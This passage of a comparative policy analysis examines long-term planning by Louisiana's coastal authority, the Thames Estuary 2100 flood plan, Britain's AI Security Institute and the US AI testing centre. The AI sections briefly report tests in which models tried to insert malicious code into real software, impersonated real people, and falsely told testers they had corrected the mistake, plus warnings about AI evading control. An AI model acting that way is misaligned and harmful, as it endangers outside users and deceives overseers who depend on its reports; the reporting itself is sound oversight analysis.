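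These totals are forecasts, and CPRA spends the money only if and when it arrives. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Louisiana's Coastal Program at a Crossroads*, complains that the agency does not publicly report how much of each year's plan it carried out. He writes for Restore the Mississippi River Delta, a coalition that supported the cancelled project, but his complaint applies to any annual plan. Without such reports, the programme could fall behind schedule unnoticed while its planned budget grows.

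The end of the settlement payments in April 2031 is a bigger problem than the drop to $770 million in fiscal 2029, which partly reflects surpluses that legislators have not yet voted on. The payments stop about two years after the next master plan is due, while the plan's $50 billion budget implies spending about $1 billion a year for half a century. Some settlement money will remain unspent after the last payment, and the higher cap on offshore revenue lasts until 2034, but neither would replace the settlement for long. CPRA's funding is more secure than that of most agencies for the next few years, but after that it depends on money that nobody has yet promised.

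### Six-year plans and yearly plans

CPRA published its first master plan in 2007. It was largely conceptual and borrowed from earlier studies, according to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan*. The 2012 plan was the first to use models to choose and prioritise projects. New plans followed in 2017 and 2023, each starting from newer data and a changed coast. CPRA began work on the 2029 plan as soon as the legislature passed the 2023 plan.

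The law originally required a new plan at least every five years. In 2018 the legislature extended the limit to six years and kept the 2017 plan in force through fiscal 2023 to avoid a gap, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 244 (SB 432)* (2018). The board can also amend a plan between rounds, with the legislature's approval. The law sets no trigger, such as a given rate of land loss, that would force an early review.

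The public can influence the plan well before the final hearings. Between July and October 2025, CPRA invited anyone to propose a project for 2029 and received 200 submissions. It published its screening method and offered one-to-one online advice. In 2025, Freer told applicants that a second call would open early in 2026 and that people whose ideas failed in the first round could revise and resubmit them. By August 2026, CPRA had moved the second call to the autumn, to coincide with the first results from the landscape model. The change lets applicants see which areas the model projects will be submerged before they propose anything, but it leaves less time for the modelling that follows. Results from the surge and damage models are due in early 2027.

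The annual plans connect this long cycle to the budget. Each lists active projects and forecasts revenue and spending for three years. Unlike the master plan, an annual plan sets an order of priority that the state must follow by law. The master plan, which CPRA calls a living document, has a legal deadline for revision, yearly funding for data and models, and four published editions that outsiders can compare.

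### The cancelled Mid-Barataria diversion

The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion was the largest restoration project in the master plan. A controlled channel would have sent river water, silt and sand into the Barataria Basin south of New Orleans, building nearly 20 square miles of land over 50 years, according to WWNO's *Environmentalists lament, while oystermen celebrate, demise of Mid-Barataria diversion* (2025). Construction began in August 2023 with settlement money. Jeff Landry, who opposed the project, became governor in January 2024 and appointed new leaders at CPRA. In July 2025 CPRA and the settlement's trustees ended the project after the state had spent most of the $618.5 million recorded in NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project* (2025). The state objected largely to the cost, which had risen from about $1.5 billion in 2016 to more than $3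 billion. Landry also warned of $50 million a year in dredging and of harm to drinking water and fisheries, according to Legal Newsline's *Lawsuits among reasons for ending $3B coastal wetlands project*. Oyster growers feared that fresh water would wipe out their beds and thought the $400 million set aside for affected communities was too little. CPRA now favours a smaller project at nearby Myrtle Grove, which its chairman believes will bring similar benefits.

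Critics reply that the state helped create the obstacles it cited. The Army Corps of Engineers suspended the project's permit after the state had ordered work to stop, according to Fortune (2025). The Deepwater Horizon Federal Trustees (2024) had already pointed CPRA to six years of evaluation and more than 13,000 pages of analysis, compiled mainly by Louisiana scientists and resource managers. Sutcliffe accuses the agency of spending months presenting an annual plan that included money for the diversion while it worked to cancel the project. The legislature had already passed that year's plan when the project was cancelled on 17 July. Under the law, the board "shall provide for implementation" of an approved plan and may not delete a project without an approved amendment, but the same section sets no penalty for abandoning one. A governor who appoints the chairman can therefore stop the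 plan's largest restoration project between revisions. A doubling of costs is a good reason to reconsider any project, but a sound revision would have compared the diversion with its replacement in the same models before dropping the diversion. Six months after the cancellation, Sutcliffe found little in CPRA's draft annual plan about what the replacement projects would achieve or when the state might build them.

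## The Environment Agency and the Thames Estuary

Tides from the North Sea travel up the Thames as far as Teddington, in south-west London. Without defences, a storm at sea that coincided with a high tide would flood low-lying parts of the city. The defences protect about 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan (TE2100), the Environment Agency relies on other people to look after most of the walls. Louisiana had a different problem with the Mid-Barataria diversion, which its governor could stop because the state was building it.

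The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, among them the Thames Barrier at Woolwich in east London. Upstream of the barrier, the walls only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the agency closes the barrier when it forecasts a tide that would spill over them. Downstream, the walls are higher because they have to hold back storm tides as well. The barrier is high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year.

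### Who has to raise the walls

The Flood and Water Management Act 2010 requires the agency to maintain a national strategy for flood and coastal risk. The 2020 version recommends adaptation pathways to flood authorities across England, an approach the agency had already used in its Thames plan, TE2100. Defra, the environment department, approved TE2100 in 2012, but the plan has a weaker legal basis than Louisiana's master plan, which a statute requires.

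The Environment Agency maintains 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 walls and embankments, but these make up 39 per cent of the total length, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years. Most of the agency's defences are downstream, while private owners and other organisations look after most of the walls in London.

An 1879 law lets the agency keep those walls in London at a specified height and condition. If an owner neglects a wall, the agency can do the work and recover the cost. The law applies on the south bank from Teddington to the River Darent, but on the north bank it stops just short of Barking Creek. Beyond these limits the agency has no express power to make owners maintain their defences, although it can ask for a contribution to the cost. Other owners maintain most of the north bank defences as far east as Aveley Bay, so between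 Barking Creek and Aveley Bay the agency has no clear power over the people who maintain most of the walls. This stretch is downstream of the barrier, where the plan's first deadline for higher walls is 2040.

The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* assigns tasks to each group. By 2030 councils should work with residents on plans for their riversides and include them in local planning policy. The agency hopes much of the work will happen through redevelopment, with developers raising the wall in front of a new building or making it strong enough to be raised later. This could save public money, but it makes flood protection depend on the property market, and an owner with no plans to build has little reason to start early. In 2023 the agency also gave itself until 2025 to set out the legal responsibilities of defence owners, more than ten years after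 the plan began.

The agency divides the estuary into 23 areas and sets a policy for each, protecting some more than others. It aims to reduce the risk of flooding in central London and, in most areas downstream, to stop the risk from growing as the sea rises. In the marshes of the outer estuary, the agency intends to maintain defences at their present level and accept more frequent floods, because higher defences would benefit very few properties. Landowners there can pay for more protection themselves.

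### Testing the plan against higher seas

For the 2023 update, the agency planned for the highest of the UK's official 2018 climate projections. In this scenario the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, or about 10 mm a year on average. Researchers digitised more than a century of records from 15 tide gauges to measure the rise so far, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*. The sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency considers the recent rate comparable to its projection, so most of the projected rise would have to come later in the century.

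National guidance calls for more cautious scenarios where a flood could do extreme damage, and the agency counts the Thames among those places. It therefore planned to test TE2100 against other rates of sea-level rise, including faster ones. Scientists cannot yet say how quickly the West Antarctic ice sheet will lose ice. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports that a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. But in the study's worst case, which includes unstable ice sheets, the sea rises by more than 15 metres by 2300.

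The agency deals with this uncertainty by fixing the heights of the defences at each stage and keeping the dates flexible. Some walls upstream of the barrier will need to be about 50 cm higher, however fast the sea rises. The agency could also switch to a different set of works if the projections changed a lot.

The Environment Agency is keeping seven options open for the Thames Barrier. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The first is to improve the existing barrier, and the second is to create four areas on the marshes to store flood water and improve the barrier later. The other two are to build a new barrier further downstream, at either Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Storing flood water would need more reliable forecasts than the agency has now.

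The other three options include a second set of gates and locks for ships. They cost more, and the agency cannot justify them on current projections. But it expects to need a barrier of this kind by 2120 whatever it chooses first, because the gates may eventually have to close on every high tide. The agency could add the second set of gates later to a new barrier at either site, so a cheaper choice now would not rule out the more expensive one.

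In 2012 the agency favoured two options: improving the existing barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. For the plan's first full review, it hired consultants to reassess the economic case, as JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* describes. The options proved much closer in value than the agency had thought, and the agency put all of them back under consideration.

The agency has also simulated how often the barrier will have to close. Each closure blocks shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average at or below 50 a year. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that the two, an Environment Agency specialist and a Southampton oceanographer, developed in 2021 and 2022. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which runs a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to find the range of results. The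 inputs include sea level, storm surges, river flow, forecast accuracy and tidal cycles that last several years. The model estimates the lowest, highest and average number of closures in future years.

The agency can use the tool to test, for example, what happens if its forecasts do not improve or how a different maintenance schedule would work. Based on the results, it brought forward the first raising of the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, since higher walls let more high tides pass without a barrier closure. This is good evidence on the second test because a documented model changed a decision. However, the model is narrower than Reclamation's, and the people who built it are also the ones who say it is useful.

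### Ten indicators and a review every five years

The agency reviews the state of the estuary every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The 2021 review covered ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- how often and how reliably the Thames Barrier operates
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and the build-up of sediment
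- habitat
- the social, cultural and commercial value of the area
- public and institutional attitudes to flood risk

The agency uses the first three to update its flood models and the heights of its defences. The condition of the walls and the barrier's record show whether it is carrying out the plan, and the figures for people and property help it decide which areas deserve more protection. Since 2009, the population of the plan's area had grown by 14 per cent. The share of defences that met their target condition had fallen from 98.6 per cent at the previous review to 97.5 per cent, just below the agency's goal of 98 per cent. The agency thought ageing and climate change were probably wearing the walls out faster than it had expected.

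Some of the indicators are too erratic to act as simple triggers. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, the limit for an average year, but it closed more than ten times in only two other years up to 2020. The review found no statistically significant increase in closures. Planners therefore use the projected height of the highest regular tides to estimate when closures will reach the limit, and the newer closure model also includes other causes.

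The 2021 findings included higher sea-level projections and a better estimate of today's high tides, both of which suggested raising the upstream walls earlier. Downstream, however, the agency had overestimated the starting height of extreme storm tides, which by itself suggested that the first raising could wait until after 2040. After further studies, the agency kept the 2040 date and changed three of the others.

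| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Decision on the Thames Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| New or improved barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists changes to the plan, including its wording and aims, and outsiders can trace the reasons for the two largest. TE2100 does well on the fourth test because the agency set its review dates in advance, paid for research between reviews and changed decisions based on the findings. The reviews are often late, though. The agency planned to publish the update in 2022 but published it in April 2023. It planned the 15-year monitoring review for 2025, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*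 (2023), the plan's main web page, records that a non-technical summary was published on 6 August 2026. The next full review should start by 2030.

### Working back from 2070

The Environment Agency works back from projected sea levels to set the deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier. The barrier is required to protect against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. On current projections, the agency expects the sea to have risen too far for the existing barrier to do this in about 2070, so a new or improved barrier has to be working by then. The agency allows 30 years for detailed design, approval and construction, so an option has to be chosen by 2040.

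By 2030 the agency plans to review the options, drop any that are no longer viable, and work out with councils and landowners how to secure the land. It needs the rights to the land by 2050. Until it chooses an option, it has to keep land available for all of them in an area where many people want to build. It has marked out four square kilometres around Long Reach and seven around Gravesend Reach as possible sites.

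The Environment Agency brought the decision forward to 2040 because it concluded that planning and approval would take longer than the 2012 plan had assumed. That plan had allowed 20 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. Sea level rise had little to do with the change. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated, which gave no reason to move the 2070 date.

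The calculation also depends on the barrier lasting until 2070. Unnamed officials told the Financial Times in August 2026 that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's report. They said heavy use had worn the structure quickly and interfered with repairs, and they expected the barrier to reach 50 closures a year by 2035. This is a second threshold for the barrier, and it could be reached well before the sea becomes too high. With a 30-year lead time, replacing the barrier by 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and replacing it by 2050 would have required one by 2020. Under the shorter lead time of the 2012 plan, the decision for a 2050 replacement would be due by 2030. An anonymous briefing is weak evidence, and the published plan still gives 2070.

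Haigh's own estimate is close to the officials'. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a press article, he warns that the barrier will reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the agency keeps closing it against river floods. These closures keep the tide out when the Thames is high after heavy rain, which leaves more room for the river water. Haigh is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency ends them, improves its forecasts and at some point raises the walls in London. The agency replied that the plan already accounts for a range of possible climates and that it would reassess the options before the next review.

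The Environment Agency's plan includes all three measures. Better forecasts would reduce how often staff close the gates against tides that turn out to be harmless. For this to work, the agency needs to predict every high tide to within 20 cm by 2040. In the five years before the 2021 review, it predicted almost all of them that accurately.

Ending the river closures is harder because it shifts risk to people in west London whom the closures now protect. The agency wants to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035 and promises to provide other protection first. According to its *West London Communities project*, the agency was still investigating what might suit each community and planned to consult residents in 2026. If the new protection is late, the agency will have to choose between exposing those neighbourhoods to flooding and wearing out the barrier that protects the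 rest of London.

### Paying for the Thames

From 2015 to March 2025, the agency and two contractors, Jacobs and Balfour Beatty, refurbished the estuary's defences under a programme worth more than £450 million. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* reports that the work better protected over 34,000 homes and saved £110 million. The team inspected the whole system first, then prioritised the defences at highest risk. A ten-year programme suits a plan updated every ten years much better than a yearly budget would. But the programme mainly kept existing defences in good condition, and most of the expensive work of raising them lies ahead. The agency has said that a major programme over the next 15 years will cover the raising and the barrier decision, without giving a budget for it.

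Nationally, the government spent £2.65 billion on flood defences in the two years to spring 2026. The Environment Agency says this better protected almost 62,000 homes and businesses, nearly 10,000 more than its target. The government has promised at least £10.5 billion up to 2036, according to the agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded*. If that includes the £2.65 billion already spent, about £7.9 billion remains for the following ten years, or £785 million a year, compared with £1.3 billion a year before. The government could spend more than the promised minimum, but a later government could also spend less.

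On the third test, a commitment of this length is a strength, and few public bodies have one. But it is still a spending decision by ministers, and the Thames has to compete for the money with hundreds of other projects. The estuary has no dedicated source of revenue like the one Louisiana's constitution reserves for its coast. In 2023 the agency set itself a 2025 deadline for an investment strategy that would look at new ways to pay for the future barrier, including contributions from businesses and infrastructure companies that benefit from it.

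The Bridgwater Tidal Barrier, a much smaller project in Somerset, gives some idea of what can happen to a barrier's cost and timetable. The agency conceived it in early 2014, after severe floods nearby, and it was still under construction in September 2026. Its two gates are each 15 metres wide, compared with 61 metres for the largest gates on the Thames Barrier. The Construction Index's *Stemming the rising tide* (2026) reports that rising prices led the agency to review the £249 million design in late 2025, when contractors were already at work on site. The engineers lowered the towers from 25 metres to 15 and moved the lifting machinery to ground level, where it is easier to maintain, without reducing the standard of protection.

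## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government, often before the public can use them. Like the Thames plan, it rests on a decision by ministers and has no statute of its own. The Environment Agency can make some owners of London flood walls repair them, but AISI needs a company's permission to inspect a model.

### A mandate without a statute

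The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million to spend and a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as its chair. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and to leave aside bias and free speech. Ministers could make these changes by announcement because no Act of Parliament defines the institute's purpose. Louisiana's legislature, by contrast, had to change the law to give CPRA one more year between plans.

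AISI remains a research body inside the science department and cannot license, fine or give orders to frontier developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. If AISI judged a model too dangerous to release, the developer could release it anyway.

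The voluntary arrangement worked well for almost three years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Then in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official who said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could have it.

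The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. Britain had no legal claim to access, so it relied on persuasion to recover it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request to the report of its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

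The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in late 2026, would not change this, because it covers the likely victims of an attack and gives AISI no right to see a model. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The MPs want a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. By custom, ministers have two months to reply to this recommendation. In August Narayan had said the government would look at regulation if it became a better way to keep the public safe, according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. On 30 November the Prime Minister's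 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the government's response to AI risks, and the only legislation it named was the cyber bill.

### What the tests measure

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers study how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether the systems behave as intended. They also examine whether a model could copy itself, manipulate people or evade attempts to control it. Other safety institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the free software that the institute wrote for running evaluations.

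One of AISI's main results in 2026 is that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete without help is growing faster. Testers give a model tasks of varying difficulty, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and find the longest ones it completes reliably. AISI at first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

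If models can complete one-hour tasks today, in two years they would complete eight-hour tasks with a doubling time of eight months, or 28-hour tasks with a doubling time of five months. These figures depend on which tasks the testers choose and how long they estimate a human would take, and a model that succeeds in a test may still fail against a well-defended network. To make its tests more realistic, AISI also uses simulated company networks, including one in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can measure progress long before it can finish the attack.

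AISI also reported in August 2026 that, in tests with live internet access, models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to insert malicious code into real software and had posed as real people to do it. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* reports that when testers asked one model for an explanation, it said it had made a mistake and corrected it, although it had not. Live access lets testers see how models treat real outsiders, which a sealed simulation could not, but it also exposes those outsiders to the model. Such episodes prove that the behaviour is possible, but testers would need to count it over many runs to learn how common it is.

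Both results are measurements, as are the institute's other listed evaluations. None of its research areas involves comparing policies across many futures. Its question about how to make society more resilient to AI comes closest, but the institute lists no model for answering it. AISI's work is therefore more like the tide gauges on the Thames than Brand and Haigh's model for predicting how often the barrier will close.

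An invented example shows what the missing step would add. Suppose a model that can complete 40-hour cyber tasks could shut down a typical hospital, today's models can manage five-hour tasks, and hospitals need 18 months to replace their weakest systems. Models would reach 40 hours after three more doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, that happens in 24 months, and the health service can wait another six months before it decides. If each takes five months, it happens in 15, and the decision is already three months late. To be ready in either case, the government should have started work when models could manage tasks of a little over three hours. AISI's measurements could inform this kind of calculation, but somebody would have to supply the lead time, set the trigger and compare the hospital programme with alternatives, such as restricting who may use the most capable models.

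The government also funds research nearer to policy through a separate body, the AI Economics Institute, which will receive another £23 million over three years to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and living standards. But this research focuses on the economy rather than safety, and studying AI's effects is different from testing competing rules against many possible futures.

### £66 million a year, and £120 million more

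AISI's regular budget is £66 million per financial year, about eight times that of its US counterpart. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for a little over three and a half years at that rate. In the October 2026 Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but does not say over what period it will be spent. It would raise the annual budget to £106 million if spread over three years, or to £186 million if spent in one year, after which the budget would drop back. The difference matters because AISI has to persuade researchers to leave better-paid jobs in industry.

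No law reserves any of this money. Ministers could cut it at the next Budget or spending review, or the department could move it to another programme. Parliament votes each year on the department's total spending, not on AISI's share. The state constitution protects Louisiana's coastal fund, and a cut there would be much more visible. AISI relies on political support. The Conservatives founded it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it and increased its funding.

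The institute is also only partly independent of industry. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it tests. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for more AISI funding, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). But AISI relies on the firms it tests for access to their models, and a developer unhappy with a critical report could be slower to share its next model. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate organisation, will be tied more directly to industry, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

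The Budget also gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases of AI agents acting out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Since no British law requires frontier developers to report such cases, the unit will have to rely partly on their openness, as AISI does.

AISI's leadership changed as well as its budget. De Zoete took over from an interim director in 2026. Jade Leung, who had helped establish the institute, stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leadership changes matter more in a body with no statutory duties, because its priorities depend more on the people in charge.

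### Reports without a timetable

AISI publishes a research agenda, technical papers and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together findings from its tests. Its description of its work gives no dates for new editions. Testing models as developers produce them suits a technology that changes by the month, but it gives outsiders no set time to ask whether and why the institute has changed its views. The department publishes an annual report, but AISI is only a small part of that report.

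The fourth test is hard for AISI to pass in any case, because it does not have a plan that it could revise. The water agencies review plans that commit somebody to build a flood wall or cut a water delivery. AISI gives information to ministers and companies, who decide what to do with it.

The institute's most prominent publication of 2026 was an unscheduled four-page letter that its directors sent on 29 November to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. They stressed that they were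 highly uncertain but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is expert judgement about the future, and it goes further than any single evaluation could.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked AISI to publish it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would cover four points:

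- people can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The letter probably strengthened a policy that Burnham had already chosen, by giving him an authoritative reason to act. He had told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted a single set of global principles for frontier AI, and had planned to make AI the main subject of the G20 presidency. By the date on the letter, he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. The week before the letter, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had helped to carry out, had forced some government services offline.

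AISI's influence here depended on trust. No law required the directors to write or the prime minister to respond, and a later prime minister could ignore the next letter and abolish the cabinet committee without breaking any rule. On the Colorado River, the Interior Secretary must decide every year how much water the Lower Basin will get, whether or not he respects the people who run the model. But AISI's warning led to a change in the machinery of government within a day, while Reclamation's formal process for new operating rules took more than three years.

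The compact will need a kind of trust that AISI cannot supply. Donald Trump has rejected international guardrails, and the G20 works by consensus. Narayan's success in October shows that the White House can change its mind about access for testers, but accepting common rules is a much bigger request.

### Would powers help or cost it access?

The MPs argue that Britain needs enforceable powers but that AISI should not hold them. They recommend a separate regulator that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide what level of risk is acceptable, and AISI would provide the evidence. Their hearings supported this view. Developers promised not to release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges its own compliance.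 Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

One argument against giving AISI statutory powers is that, as the MPs acknowledge, American and Chinese firms make most of the best models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing it there late or not at all. AISI staff also have privileged access to some companies' development methods and advise on safety decisions, arrangements that would be hard to specify in law. Once a statute sets out what a firm must hand over, its lawyers may advise it to hand over nothing else. De Zoete has credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test the models that mark big jumps in capability, and Narayan called its access before release "really,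 really unique".

The events of September weaken both arguments. Goodwill between AISI and the companies did not protect AISI's access, because the obstacle was the US government. A British law might not have protected it either, since Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from London and a conflicting request from Washington. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would at least have given Anthropic a commercial reason to press Washington for permission. It would have done little to give AISI access to models that companies use only internally or sell only in the United States.

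Keeping the regulator separate from AISI, much as Congress separated air-accident investigators from the aviation regulator, would reduce the risk to AISI's relationships with developers. The separation would not be complete, because a developer would know that AISI's findings could lead the regulator to delay its product. Even so, it seems better than having the same staff advise a company in confidence and also decide whether to ban its model.

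Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They want it to set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, so that the national accreditation service can certify those firms and public bodies can hire them. Inspect could become the industry's standard tool. They also suggest that AISI do more research on how to verify developers' claims about their systems and how to identify and trace AI agents. Much of this work could continue even if Washington again stopped American companies from sharing new models. They accept that setting requirements for industry goes beyond the institute's present remit, which ministers would have to widen.

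## The US government's AI testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department. Like AISI, it has no statute of its own and cannot make a company hand over a model. Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress could give CAISSI legal powers over them far more easily than Parliament could do the same for AISI. Congress has not done so, and CAISSI has less money, fewer staff and apparently less influence on its own government than AISI has on Britain's.

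### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

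The centre's present name came into use in autumn 2026. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in other non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order probably also explains why a NIST web page on AI created in 2017 is titled *Super intelligence*. Congress gives the centre some money each year but has never passed a law setting out its duties, so the Commerce Secretary can rename it, reorganise it or change its work by administrative decision.

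The centre is formally part of NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head since July 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but this seems to be loose wording, since the article also mentions the centre's "parent institute".

The centre's informal position is less certain. On 12 October Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carried the story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the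 centre six months earlier. Four weeks after the Reuters report, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Both stories rely on anonymous sources. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, and the Associated Press cited two former government officials. A closer link to the White House is likely, because the two newsrooms apparently heard similar things from different people, but nobody has confirmed it on the record. The details also differ. The first story describes people changing jobs, while the second describes only a new reporting line.

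### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. The removal is well documented, but the reason is less so. The Washington Post reported that the White House had learned of his time at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and left in July after three months, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

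The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Outsiders can check that the reports stopped, but the reason is not public. In August members of Congress began asking about the halt.

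Transformer also argues that the centre had only a marginal role in the year's main decisions about releasing models. While Fall was director, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In Transformer's account, the decision on Anthropic resulted from a contest for influence among people close to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall later held technical meetings with the company, but it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

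Much of this story depends on people the public cannot identify, but anyone can check the documents that developers publish with each new model, which describe how they and others tested it. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have passed on its findings in confidence, so this difference is weak evidence of the quality of its work. But the public can see almost nothing of what the centre achieved, while some of AISI's results are public.

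### What the centre tests

CAISI evaluates American models under voluntary agreements and gives the developers feedback. It is also supposed to coordinate federal agencies on AI risks, and it tests foreign models. In September 2025, it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found DeepSeek's behind on performance, cost and security. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington, and two people familiar with the centre said that testing continued through the turmoil of 2026.

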